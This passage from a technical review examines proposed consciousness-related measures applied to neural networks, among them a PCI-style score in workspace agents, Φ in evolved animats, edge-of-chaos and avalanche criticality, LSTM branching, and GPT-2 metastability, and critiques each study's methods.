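The measures could still have a more modest role in testing whether a trained agent uses its workspace. An engineer's diagram may show that the agent has a workspace, but not whether it learned to use it. If disturbing the workspace has widespread and varied effects, and those effects disappear when the workspace is removed, that is evidence that the workspace broadcasts information. This would support one of the indicator properties, but its relevance to consciousness would depend on how much confidence one has in global workspace theory.

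## Perturbational complexity in agents built with and without a global workspace

In an experiment published in December 2025, Phua trained small neural-network agents, with and without a workspace, to act in a simulated room. Phua then disturbed their internal activity with noise and calculated a score modelled on PCI. The agents with a workspace scored less than half as high as those without. This is probably because a workspace stores information, and stored values repeat from step to step. If so, the low score is weak evidence about integration or broadcasting.

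### The agents and their task

Each agent moves around a small empty room, sees a patch of 7 by 7 squares and picks one of seven actions at every step. In an episode of up to 32 steps, a colour cue and an object-type cue appear briefly. The agent has to remember both while it moves, then report the colour at one signal and the object type at a later one.

Phua compared three designs:

- A0 is a feedforward network with no memory. Its activations depend only on what it sees at that step.
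- A1 is a recurrent network whose 64 hidden units carry information from one step to the next.
- B1 also has a workspace of four slots, each of which holds 16 numbers. The part of the network that chooses actions reads the slots directly.

The agents learned by imitating the actions of a hand-written program that knew the rules and solved the task. All the designs therefore learned from the same kind of examples, and none could do better just by exploring the room more successfully. Phua trained 20 copies of each design from different random starting points.

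B1 depended heavily on its workspace. It reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with all four slots, 28.1% with two, and 0% with none. Phua built in this dependence by sending the cues only to the workspace. A0 and A1 have no workspace, so they never received the cues. They chose the right action on 16.1% and 15.2% of steps, compared with 90.7% for B1 and 14.3% for random guessing.

### The calculation and the result

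Phua's score, PCI-A, takes four steps:

1. Inject a pulse of random noise into the workspace.
2. Record the state of the workspace over the following steps.
3. Convert the recorded numbers into zeros and ones.
4. Compress the result with a Lempel-Ziv method like the one in gzip, a common program for shrinking files. The size of the compressed file gives the score.

| Agent | Average PCI-A | Standard deviation across 20 copies |
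|---|---|---|
| A0, feedforward | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| A1, recurrent | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| B1, with workspace | 0.33 | 0.02 |

B1's average is more than 20 standard deviations below A1's, so chance can't explain the gap. The difference between A0 and A1 is much less certain, because A0's scores vary so widely that a gap of 0.06 could easily arise by chance. The agent with no memory scored highest on average, but the evidence is much stronger that the agent with a workspace scored lowest.

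Phua calls the result an inversion because, if PCI carried over directly to machines, more integrated designs would be expected to score higher. Integrated information theory makes no such prediction for software, since it applies to the physical hardware. Global workspace theory does suggest that a disturbance should spread further if it reaches the workspace. But PCI-A records only the workspace, so it can't show whether the disturbance spread to the rest of the network. The equivalent in a brain would be to stimulate one patch of cortex and record only from that patch.

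### Phua's explanations

Phua gives three possible reasons for the low score, which could all be true. One is that the activity may be redundant. If a shared broadcast drives many units, their activity becomes more alike and easier to compress. Broadcasting, which is central to global workspace theory, would then lower the score.

Another possibility is that the workspace and its normalisation pull activity back towards a few stable patterns after a disturbance. A different test in the same study counts against this. When Phua added noise at 4% of the size of the workspace's normal activity, B1's accuracy fell from 100% to 75%, and with 10% noise it was close to chance. An agent that quickly corrected disturbances should have been less affected. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because the noise could affect B1's choice of action before the slots had time to recover.

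Phua also suggests that the baselines scored high because they were failing. A pulse can push an agent into situations it never met in training, where its activity becomes erratic and hard to compress. The near-chance accuracy of A0 and A1 makes this plausible. If Phua measured PCI-A with the cues hidden in the same way, the test compared an agent that could do the task with two that could not.

### Storage as a simpler explanation

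Slots are useful because they keep values nearly constant, which an agent needs in order to remember a colour for 20 steps. Phua notes that these agents rarely write cues to their slots. Suppose that all 64 numbers in the workspace stay fixed for 32 steps. The recording then has 2,048 binary digits, but everything after the first 64 is repetition. The LZ76 algorithm would find about 14 blocks, compared with a reference value of 186 for random digits, so the normalised score would be below 0.1. The noise pulse would add little even if the slots stored it perfectly, because it would become part of the constant pattern.

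Such persistence greatly lowers Lempel-Ziv complexity. In *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026) generated binary series with a controlled correlation $\rho$ between consecutive digits. Complexity fell steadily as $\rho$ rose, and they found the same relationship in human EEG. In their simplest model, zeros and ones are equally common and each digit differs from the one before with probability $q = (1-\rho)/2$. For long series, the normalised complexity approaches the value that PCI's source entropy formula gives with $q$ as the fraction of ones. This value is 0.78, the score of A1, if digits change on 23% of steps, and 0.33, the score of B1, if they change on 6%. If PCI-A is on a similar scale, a difference in persistence could produce the whole gap, even if the units had no influence on one another.

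An agent with private slots would be a good null model. It would have the same four slots, but a different part of the network would read each one, so it could store the cues without broadcasting them. If this agent also scored about 0.33, storage would be enough to explain the result. If it scored much higher, broadcasting would be the more likely cause.

### Differences between the recordings

PCI-A is defined only in terms of the workspace, which A0 and A1 lack, so their scores must come from other activations. In a separate noise test on a recurrent agent without a workspace, Phua disturbed the hidden state instead, which would also make sense for A1.

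No substitution works for A0, because it is a feedforward network and keeps nothing from one step to the next. The direct effect of a pulse disappears after one step, and the pulse can affect later steps only by changing an action, which changes what the agent sees next. A recording of A0 over several steps therefore mostly reflects how varied its surroundings look as it moves, so its score of 0.84 doesn't measure how a disturbance spreads inside the network.

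Size and normalisation also complicate the comparison. A1's hidden state and B1's workspace both contain 64 numbers, so the two recordings could be equally long, but B1 also has a hidden state and so has more memory overall. Phua normalised the workspace activity to a variance of 1. The hidden units in a standard recurrent network of A1's type stay between −1 and 1, so their variance is usually smaller. A pulse of the same size would then disturb A1 more strongly than B1.

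PCI-A compresses the whole recording, including what the workspace would have contained without the pulse, whereas the original PCI compresses only the statistically significant part of an averaged response. In an artificial agent, a researcher could isolate the response exactly by running the same episode with and without the pulse and compressing only the difference.

Phua concludes that the inversion is specific to this setting and doesn't refute PCI in people. Differences between the two procedures support this conclusion. PCI's record comes from comparing states of the same brain, whereas Phua compared three designs using one recording method that suits only one of them. The result does count against ranking designs simply by perturbing each network and comparing the compressed sizes of the responses.

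### The contrast between successes and failures

Because failure might inflate the score, Phua also calculated how much higher it was on successful trials than on failed ones:

$$\Delta\text{PCI} = \text{PCI-A}_{\text{correct}} - \text{PCI-A}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Phua used this contrast, ΔPCI, to help predict how much accuracy agents would lose under unfamiliar conditions. An index of broadcasting explained about 15% of the variance in this loss, and adding ΔPCI raised the figure to about 17%. Higher ΔPCI was associated with larger losses, and so with worse generalisation.

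Calculating ΔPCI also requires failed trials to compare with successful ones. If success means reporting both cues, B1 failed in only about 3 of 640 test episodes, and most of its 20 copies never failed. ΔPCI could be calculated for those copies only under harder conditions.

The broadcast index has a more basic problem, because its range depends on the number of slots. For each slot, Phua measured how similar its contents were to those of every other slot and calculated

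$$P = 1 - \sum_j s_j^2$$

where $s_j$ is the share of the total similarity that comes from slot $j$. With four slots, each slot has three others to compare with, and equal shares give the maximum of 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. With two slots, there is only one other, its share is 1, and $P$ is 0. Phua reports averages of 0.66 with four slots and 0.03 with two. The drop is therefore almost entirely a consequence of counting slots, and would occur whether or not the agent used them to broadcast anything.

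### Complexity in networks where Φ is known

Complexity can track Φ better when researchers choose the systems and units more carefully. Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, studied 56 networks, each with three or four internal units, that they had evolved in simulation by selecting for high Φ. They set each network to every possible state and counted how many different states could follow. This count had a correlation of 0.67 with average Φ, after an adjustment for network size.

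Marshall and colleagues also fed varied inputs to the 46 networks that responded to their surroundings. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of the internal units had a correlation of 0.41 with average Φ and accounted for about 16% of the variance. Measures based on the sensors did not correlate significantly with Φ.

A high complexity score suggests a high Φ only under two conditions. The system must already be integrated, because a camera can enter a huge number of states and still have a Φ of 0. The researcher must also count only the units in the integrated part, since adding others can raise complexity without changing Φ. A0 fails the first condition because it is feedforward, so a high score gives no reason to think its Φ is high. For B1, nobody has established which units should be counted.

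### Neural complexity in evolved agents

An older study of artificial evolution includes the kind of control that Phua's comparison lacks. *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology* (Yaeger and Sporns, 2006) measured neural complexity in Polyworld, a simulated world whose agents eat, fight and mate. Genes determine the wiring of each agent's neural network, and the connections change as the agent learns. The program recorded every unit from the agent's birth to its death.

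Yaeger and Sporns used a simplified formula that avoids going through every group of units:

$$C(X) = H(X) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i \mid X_{-i})$$

Each term in the sum is the uncertainty that remains about one unit given the states of all the others. $C$ is 0 for three separate coin tosses, 1 for three copies of one toss, and 2 for two tosses together with their XOR. The original formula gives 1 for both of the last two systems, so the simplified version doesn't always rank systems in the same way. Yaeger and Sporns also estimated the entropies from correlations between pairs of units, which would miss an interaction like XOR.

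Complexity rose modestly but significantly over ten runs. Natural selection might have favoured it, or random mutation alone might have moved the networks away from their starting point.

To separate these explanations, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns ran each simulation twice in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011, first published in 2008). In the first run, agents survived and bred according to how well they coped. In the second, births and deaths happened at the same times as in the first, but the program chose at random which agents bred and which died. Both runs therefore had the same population size and a similar amount of genetic change, but only the first had natural selection.

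Complexity grew faster with selection for about the first 4,000 steps, while the agents were adapting to their world, and then levelled off. Complexity in the runs without selection overtook it by about step 7,000 and stayed higher, averaging about 0.33 compared with 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues suggest that once good enough behaviour had spread, selection mostly removed changes to it. In the runs without selection, the networks could keep changing at random. Three of the ten runs with selection later rose to about the level of the unselected ones, apparently because the agents had found new or better behaviour.

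A rise in complexity could therefore accompany useful adaptation, but a high level was not evidence of it. Yaeger and colleagues also selected agents for complexity alone. The average reached about 0.9, roughly three times as high, but the agents only spun in place. The researchers suspect that spinning increased the variety and the correlations in what the agents saw, in which case evolution had raised the score by changing the input.

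Random change is not a perfectly neutral baseline either. A follow-up, *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function* (Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues, 2010), found that even unselected networks had more tightly clustered connections than random networks of the same size. The genes specify connections between groups of units, so the encoding favours clusters.

### Later studies of agents

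A more recent experiment used a similar control and found that network size was the main influence. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved feedforward networks that learned to find edible food and avoid poison. They scored each network's wiring, rather than its activity, on the balance between separate modules and short paths across the network. The scores rose over the generations, but networks of a given size had much the same range of scores when fitness was assigned at random, so the increase was probably a by-product of growth. The score is a ratio, so a network with little of either property can score as high as one with plenty of both.

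In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) evolved agents to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each agent had four internal units, few enough to calculate Φ exactly. Φ rose over 60,000 generations, and rose more in tasks that required the agents to remember a sequence of sensor readings. Agents with so few units need feedback to retain a long sequence, and Φ can't be above 0 without feedback. Memory was therefore associated with higher Φ in these agents, whereas in Phua's experiment the agent with the most memory had the lowest PCI-A.

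The social environment can also affect Φ. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports that agents had lower Φ when they evolved alone, or without a penalty that made their success depend on others, than when they evolved in medium-sized groups.

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) moved from evolved networks to larger ones that learn from rewards. They trained feedforward and recurrent agents on six tasks, from balancing a pole to surviving in a simple version of Minecraft. They calculated causal emergence in a layer of 64 units, that is, the information the whole layer gives about its future beyond what its parts give separately. Causal emergence early in training predicted the final reward better than standard measures such as entropy did.

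Pigozzi and Levin use the measure as a sign of how integrated an agent is, not of whether it is conscious. To make the calculation manageable, they divided the 64 units into two groups and averaged the activity in each, which lost the interactions within each group. Their feedforward agents, like A0, have no memory inside the network, so one state of the layer can affect the next only through the agent's actions and the world's response. Such an agent's score therefore depends on how predictable its surroundings are as well as on what its network has learned.

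## Closeness to criticality in untrained and trained networks

Deep networks can be close to a critical point before training. Engineers often initialize them near one on purpose, because very deep networks are otherwise hard to train. Avalanches in networks with random weights can also follow power laws, which neuroscientists treat as a sign of criticality in brains. There is less evidence that trained networks stay near a critical point. In the most detailed study of one type of network, averaging over many different inputs may explain part of the result.

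### How signals change from layer to layer

The standard theory comes from Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. It describes a feedforward network with $N$ units in each layer. Before training, each weight is a random number with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. Each unit also has a bias, a constant added to its input, which is random with variance $\sigma_b^2$. If $\phi$ is the function that each unit applies, the total input to unit $i$ in the next layer is

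$$z_i^{\ell+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}\,\phi(z_j^{\ell}) + b_i$$

This sum has many independent random terms, so in a very wide layer it follows a normal distribution with mean 0. Its variance $q$, which measures the strength of the signal, depends only on the variance in the layer before:

$$q^{\ell+1} = \sigma_w^2\,E\!\left[\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^{\ell}}\,\xi\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

Here $\xi$ is a standard normal variable. The calculation is mean-field, meaning it replaces an average over the units with its expected value.

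A common choice for $\phi$ is tanh, an S-shaped function that hardly changes small numbers but squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. For small $x$, $\tanh^2 x \approx x^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}x^4$. The average of $x^4$ for a normal variable with variance $q$ is $3q^2$, so without biases

$$q^{\ell+1} \approx \sigma_w^2\left(q^{\ell} - 2(q^{\ell})^2\right)$$

Activity dies out if the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. Slightly above 1, a weak signal grows until the activation function's squeezing stops its growth at a variance of $q^* = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/\sigma_w^2)$. At exactly 1, the signal still fades, but its variance falls only as $1/(2\ell)$ with depth $\ell$, to about 0.005 after 100 layers.

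Poole and colleagues also followed two similar inputs through the same network. A small difference between them is multiplied at each unit by the slope of $\phi$, so the squared distance grows in every layer by a factor of

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,E\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,\xi\right)^2\right]$$

The edge of chaos is where $\chi_1 = 1$. Without biases and with a weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ of 1 or less, the signal fades towards 0, where the slope of tanh is 1, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2$. The edge of chaos is therefore also at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$.

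Biases keep the signal from dying out at any weight variance, which removes the first of the two boundaries. The second, the edge of chaos, moves to larger weight variances as the bias variance grows, because biases push units onto the flatter parts of tanh. At a bias variance of 0.09, for example, it lies at a weight variance of about 1.95.

### Why engineers start networks near the edge of chaos

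Training sends an error signal backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that the squared size of this signal also changes by a factor of $\chi_1$ per layer. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original value, so the early layers hardly learn. A factor of 1.1 makes it about 14,000 times as large, and the updates are then far too big.

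On the ordered side of the edge, differences between inputs fade over a typical depth of $-1/\ln\chi_1$ layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 300 layers to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Training worked up to about six times the typical depth, which is 57 layers if $\chi_1$ is 0.9. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the critical point because two copies of the same input become different when different units are off. Switching off 1% of the units limited training to about 100 layers.

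This theory explains why a designer would want a network near the edge of chaos without referring to anything relevant to a theory of consciousness. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that starting on the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

The location of the edge of chaos also depends on the network's width. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, treats the logarithm of the distance between two inputs as a random walk, since each layer multiplies the distance by a slightly different random factor. If the factor is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, the average distance over many networks stays the same. But a typical network has about equal numbers of each factor, and 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so its distance shrinks. A typical network with 64 units per layer, placed on the mean-field edge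 of chaos, shrinks squared distances 14-fold over 100 layers.

With a bias variance of 0.05, the weight variance has to be about $8/N$ above the mean-field value to preserve the distance in a typical network, but slightly below it to preserve the average distance over many networks. A statement about how far a network is from criticality should therefore specify whether it refers to the typical network or the average.

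The exact location of the edge matters less for training. Caesar trained networks of 96 layers with 64 units each on MNIST. Their accuracy averaged 90.3% when started on the corrected edge and 89.3% on the mean-field edge, a difference within the margin of error. A standard initialization with no biases and a weight variance of 1, which is the mean-field critical point, gave only 71.3%.

### Avalanches in networks with random weights

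*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) looked for avalanches in untrained tanh networks with 3,000 layers and between 25 and 1,000 units per layer. They fed in a weak random signal and counted an avalanche as ending when the signal first became weaker than at the start. An avalanche's duration is the number of layers it lasts, and its size is the total signal strength above the starting level. They collected about four million avalanches for each width.

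Sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. The table compares the exponents with those of three other systems. The last column gives $\gamma$, the exponent that links size to duration, calculated from the other two exponents.

| System | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Implied $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks, extrapolated to infinite width | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
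| Magnets whose magnetisation changes in jumps (Barkhausen noise) | 1.33 ± 0.05 | 1.50 ± 0.07 | 1.5 |
| Random walk with no drift | 4/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Mean-field branching process | 3/2 | 2 | 2 |

Ghavasieh and colleagues checked $\gamma$ in two more ways for the widest network. The average size of avalanches of each duration gave 1.53, and rescaling avalanches of different durations so that their shapes matched gave 1.58 ± 0.11. The exponents for that width implied 1.59, so the three values agree fairly well.

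Caesar's theory offers a simple explanation for these numbers. At the critical point, the logarithm of the signal strength follows a random walk with no drift, and an avalanche lasts until the walk first falls below its starting level. The chance that the walk stays above its start for $n$ steps falls as $n^{-1/2}$, which gives a duration exponent of 3/2. A walk that lasts $D$ steps typically rises to a height proportional to $\sqrt{D}$, so the area under it is proportional to $D^{3/2}$ and $\gamma$ is 3/2. The relation between the exponents then gives a size exponent of 1 + (1/2)/(3/2) = 4/3.

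The avalanches can therefore pass the strict exponent test without any learning. They also occur in feedforward networks, which have no workspace and have a Φ of 0 under integrated information theory. Anyone who finds power-law avalanches across the layers of a trained network should first check whether the same network has them with random weights.

The power laws are also weaker evidence than they look, because Ghavasieh and colleagues chose the weight variance for each width by searching for the straightest power laws. The variances they chose exceeded 1 by 0.03 for 25 units and by 0.001 for 1,000 units. Under Caesar's condition, a single signal has no drift when the variance exceeds 1 by about $1/N$, which is 0.04 and 0.001 for these widths, so the search probably found the point where the random walk stops drifting. The values of the exponents and their agreement with one another are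 better evidence, because they were not criteria in the search.

### Susceptibility and learning

Ghavasieh and colleagues wanted to explain why many networks on the edge of chaos train badly. They argue that learning depends more on susceptibility, which is how much the final signal strength changes when the weight variance changes slightly. Without biases, the mean-field theory gives

$$\chi_{\sigma_w^2} = \frac{d\sqrt{q^*}}{d\sigma_w^2} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_w^3\sqrt{\sigma_w^2-1}}$$

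Without biases, susceptibility is about 1 at a weight variance of 1.1 and 3.5 at 1.01, and it grows without limit as the variance approaches 1 from above. With biases, susceptibility has a finite peak that shrinks and eventually vanishes as the biases grow. The edge of chaos still exists after the peak vanishes. A network at the edge preserves the similarity between two inputs, but the strength of each signal can quickly settle to the same fixed value, losing any information carried by the strength.

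To test this, the researchers trained networks with 300 layers of 300 units, using many combinations of initial weight and bias variance. The weight variance at which networks became trainable correlated with the location of the susceptibility peak, at 0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Higher peaks also tended to occur with a wider range of trainable settings, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.58. At a bias variance of about 0.006, the networks did not learn MNIST at any weight variance tested. The trainable range also narrowed as depth increased from 200 to 500 layers, so the choice of initial variances matters more in deeper networks.

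Caesar's results suggest another reason for the failures. The condition $\chi_1 = 1$ preserves only very small differences between inputs. Larger differences still shrink on the edge of chaos, and they shrink faster when the signal is strong, as it is with large biases. After enough layers, this compression leaves pairs of inputs almost equally similar, even if some pairs began much more alike than others. Extending Caesar's limit for compression to 300 layers gives a bias variance below 0.001, so networks at 0.006 should have trouble even if susceptibility plays no direct role. The correlations fit both explanations, because susceptibility falls and compression increases as the biases grow.

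Ghavasieh and colleagues also measured learning only by accuracy on the training images. Their results show which starting points let a network fit its data, but provide little evidence of how well it handles new images.

Ghavasieh and colleagues call the best region quasi-critical because biases and strong inputs keep networks away from the exact critical point. Engineers usually rescale inputs to a typical size of 1. When Ghavasieh and colleagues raised the input strength from 0.1 to 1, the weight variance that produced the best power laws rose from about 1.005 to 1.025. The apparent distance from criticality therefore depends partly on how an experimenter scales the data.

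### From starting weights to trained networks

The same study also tested three ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks with shortcuts that let signals skip some operations. Their layers function too differently to share one threshold, so the study set a threshold for each layer from the mean and spread of its activity. Avalanches again roughly followed power laws, though the fits were poorer than for the simpler networks, and $\gamma$ was about 2, as in a mean-field branching process. These ResNets also had random weights, so the results don't show that a trained image classifier is critical.

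Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect training to leave a network near its critical point. At a critical point, avalanches have no typical size, but a task introduces its own scales, which push the network away from that point. They suggest that some part of a trained network's activity might stay critical even if the whole does not. By contrast, *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) reports that several kinds of feedforward network perform best when their long-run stability is at the edge of chaos. It was an open question how training would bring them there. Determining whether training moves a network toward or away from criticality requires measuring the same network before, during and after training.

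### Trained LSTMs

Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, made such measurements on long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which have gates that control what they store and discard. Because these networks are recurrent, their avalanches unfold from token to token rather than from layer to layer. Ren and Feng trained networks of nine sizes, with 8 to 128 hidden units, to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, using 28 random seeds for each size. They recorded the hidden units as each network processed 15,000 new reviews.

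A unit counted as active when its value differed from its own average over the review by more than a threshold. Near the epoch (pass through the training data) with the best test results, avalanche sizes in networks with 8 units followed a power law up to a cutoff. Early in training, large avalanches were much rarer. Networks with 16 or more units did not show a clear power law at either stage. The exponent for the smallest networks changed substantially when Ren and Feng varied the threshold between 1 and 2 standard deviations, whereas in a simple branching process it would stay at 3/2.

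Using one threshold for every size makes small and large networks hard to compare. If units were independent and normally distributed, each would be active at 13% of tokens with a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. Eight such units would all be silent at 32% of tokens, but 128 would all be silent at only about one token in 100 million. Real units are correlated, so they are all silent more often than that, but separate avalanches are still more likely to merge in a large network. This merging could hide a power law even if the underlying dynamics were the same as in a small network.

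The branching parameter is a fairer comparison, because estimating it doesn't require silent periods. Ren and Feng estimated it by multistep regression, using correlations over up to 10 tokens. In small networks, it rose during training to about 0.9 near the best epoch, clearly below the critical value of 1. It was lower still in larger networks. The same pattern appeared when they summed the units' activity without a threshold.

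Training therefore changed the dynamics, but the networks did not need to be near criticality to perform well. Most of them, whatever their size, reached a test accuracy of about 87%. Judging a film review may not need the long memory that near-critical dynamics can provide. Using a network of spiking units on a brain-inspired chip, Cramer and colleagues (2020) had already found that criticality improved performance on complex tasks but worsened it on simple ones.

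### How a mixture of reviews can produce a power law

Activity in the trained LSTMs stayed correlated over much longer stretches of text than a branching parameter $m$ of 0.9 or less allows. At $m = 0.9$, less than 1% of the correlation would remain after 50 tokens. The measured correlations fell roughly as a power law before a final cutoff.

Ren and Feng propose that each review has its own branching parameter, always below 1. If a third of reviews had a value of 0.5, a third 0.9 and a third 0.99, their average correlation would be 0.80 after 1 token, 0.42 after 10 and 0.12 after 100. A single process with a correlation of 0.80 after 1 token would fall to about 0.10 after 10 and practically to 0 after 100. The average lasts longer because the reviews with the slowest decay dominate it at long distances.

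With the right mixture, the average follows an exact power law. If $m = e^{-\lambda}$ and reviews with decay rate $\lambda$ have a weight proportional to $\lambda^{\eta-1}$, then

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma(\eta)}\int_0^\infty \lambda^{\eta-1}e^{-\lambda k}\,d\lambda = k^{-\eta}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which only sets the scale. Every process in the mixture is subcritical and fades exponentially, yet the average has no typical timescale. Excluding the reviews closest to $m = 1$ adds the cutoff seen in the data.

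The same mixture affects avalanche sizes. For one review, they follow a power law with exponent 3/2 up to a cutoff that grows as $m$ approaches 1. Let $\delta$ be the distance of the most nearly critical review from 1, and $\epsilon$ how much lower another review's value is. Averaging over the reviews gives

$$P(S) \propto S^{-3/2}\int_0^\infty \epsilon^{\eta-1}\,e^{-S(\delta+\epsilon)^2/C}\,d\epsilon$$

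where $C$ is a constant. Ren and Feng conclude that the exponent is $3/2+\eta$, but to get this they drop the $\epsilon^2$ term, which is justified only for avalanches beyond the cutoff $C/\delta^2$. A power law would be visible below the cutoff, where $\delta$ hardly matters and the integral is proportional to $S^{-\eta/2}$. The exponent there should therefore be

$$\tau_s = \frac{3}{2} + \frac{\eta}{2}$$

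For the smallest networks, the measured correlations suggest an $\eta$ of about 0.2, so the predicted exponent is 1.6 instead of 1.7. The measured exponent depends too much on the choice of threshold to determine which prediction is right.

If this explanation is correct, the power law comes partly from the set of reviews. Someone could make it steeper or remove it by choosing different reviews, without changing the network's weights. The network still matters, since large and small networks respond differently to the same reviews. But a score from such an average doesn't describe the network's state at any one time, which is what a measure of conscious level is supposed to do.

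Ren and Feng inferred the spread of branching parameters from averaged correlations rather than measuring the parameter for each review. They also averaged over networks trained from different seeds before fitting the power law, so some of the spread could come from differences between networks. Reviews shorter than 500 tokens were padded to that length, and the switch between filler and real text could also keep activity correlated over long distances. A better test would use one network and full-length reviews with similar branching parameters. The mixture explanation predicts that correlations would then decay exponentially instead of following a power law.

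### Different meanings of "critical" in language models

Some researchers have described language models as critical or chaotic on the basis of other measurements. In *PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality*, Gokden (2026) trained small language models of about 110 million parameters with an unusual form of attention, in which the model calculates tables of numbers from its input that help determine which tokens influence one another. Gokden calls a model near-critical if these tables barely change from one run to another. For Ghavasieh and colleagues, being near the critical point means that a network responds strongly to small changes, which is almost the opposite.

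Gokden varied how fast the models learned and how gradually training started. The five near-critical models had average benchmark scores of 41.0 to 42.6, while two models that Gokden classes as subcritical averaged 35.5. One of the subcritical models produced what looked like random words, so the measure partly separates working models from broken ones. The best near-critical model had also trained on about five times as much text as the other four.

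Gokden did not measure avalanches or a branching parameter. In an ordinary transformer, the final table in this calculation is the same for every input. Any ordinary transformer, even one with random weights, would count as perfectly critical by a score based on that table.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, use a measure closer to the Lyapunov exponent. They slightly changed one activation in a 40-layer Qwen language model and labelled a position in the next layer divergent if its value changed by more than the original activation had. For the sentence "Cats are animals", most positions in the early layers were convergent, while many in the deeper layers were divergent. Li and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers contain chaotic regions.

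Measuring each number separately can give the wrong answer about whether a disturbance to the whole state grows or shrinks. Each token's state in this model has 5,120 numbers. If a change to one of them altered all 5,120 in the next layer by a tenth as much, every position would count as convergent, but the total distance between the original and disturbed states would have grown about sevenfold. The opposite error can occur in deeper layers, where Li and colleagues found that the states themselves grow by about 8% per layer. A disturbance that grows at the same rate would count as divergent even though it stays the same size relative to the state.

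They also set the smallest 5% of activations in every layer to 0, which lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by more than 20%. This shows that the model is easily damaged, but so are many systems that aren't chaotic. Chaos requires a tiny initial difference to keep growing by itself, but this experiment disturbed the model again at every layer.

Farid compared language models before and after training. In Pythia, a family of open models, training made each layer amplify disturbances more, but the directions one layer amplified aligned less well with those the next layer amplified. A disturbance that grows in one layer may therefore grow much less in the next, so adding up the amplification in separate layers isn't enough to show that the whole model is chaotic.

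## Metastability in GPT-2 while it writes text

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, treated each token a language model generates as a time step. They calculated metastability and a detrended fluctuation exponent from the model's activations and combined these into an index. The index was highest for prompts that called for reasoning and lowest for those that called for repetition. However, the metastability values are about what unrelated channels would produce by chance, and the conditions could affect the recorded activations only through the text.

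### Five ways of generating text

The model was GPT-2-medium, which has 345 million parameters and 24 layers, or blocks. In each run, it wrote 256 tokens after a prompt. At every token, Ugail and Howard recorded 32 of the 1,024 numbers in the token's state at each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, which gave 128 channels with 256 values each. They call block 10 late, but it is in the first half of the network.

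They compared five conditions, with 15 runs in each:

- Reasoning: the prompts asked for things like a proof that two odd numbers have an even sum. The sampling temperature was 1.
- Repetition: the prompts asked the model to repeat a word or phrase, at a temperature of 0.7.
- Noisy sampling: the reasoning prompts again, at a temperature of 2.5. The model chose among the 200 likeliest tokens instead of the likeliest 50.
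- Pruned heads: the reasoning prompts, with 12 of the 16 attention heads removed from each of blocks 20 to 23. Heads are separate attention calculations that run side by side within a block.
- Weight noise: the reasoning prompts, with small random changes to the weights in blocks 20 to 23.

Each run used a prompt drawn at random from a set of ten, so a typical condition included about eight different prompts. GPT-2 was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so the labels describe the prompts and not necessarily what the model wrote.

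For each run, Ugail and Howard averaged the fluctuation exponent $\alpha$ over all channels and converted it into a score that peaks at 0.7, a value they considered typical of waking EEG:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left[-\frac{(\alpha-0.7)^2}{2\times 0.15^2}\right]$$

For metastability, they filtered each channel to keep rhythms that repeat every 7 to 20 tokens, then took the standard deviation of the Kuramoto order parameter $R$. They rescaled both scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all 75 runs, then averaged them to get the index, $\Psi'$. Because $\Psi'$ only measures a run relative to the other 74, it can't be compared with a value from a brain or another model.

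| Condition | Exponent | Tuned exponent | Metastability | Index $\Psi'$ (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Weight noise | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |
| Pruned heads | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |

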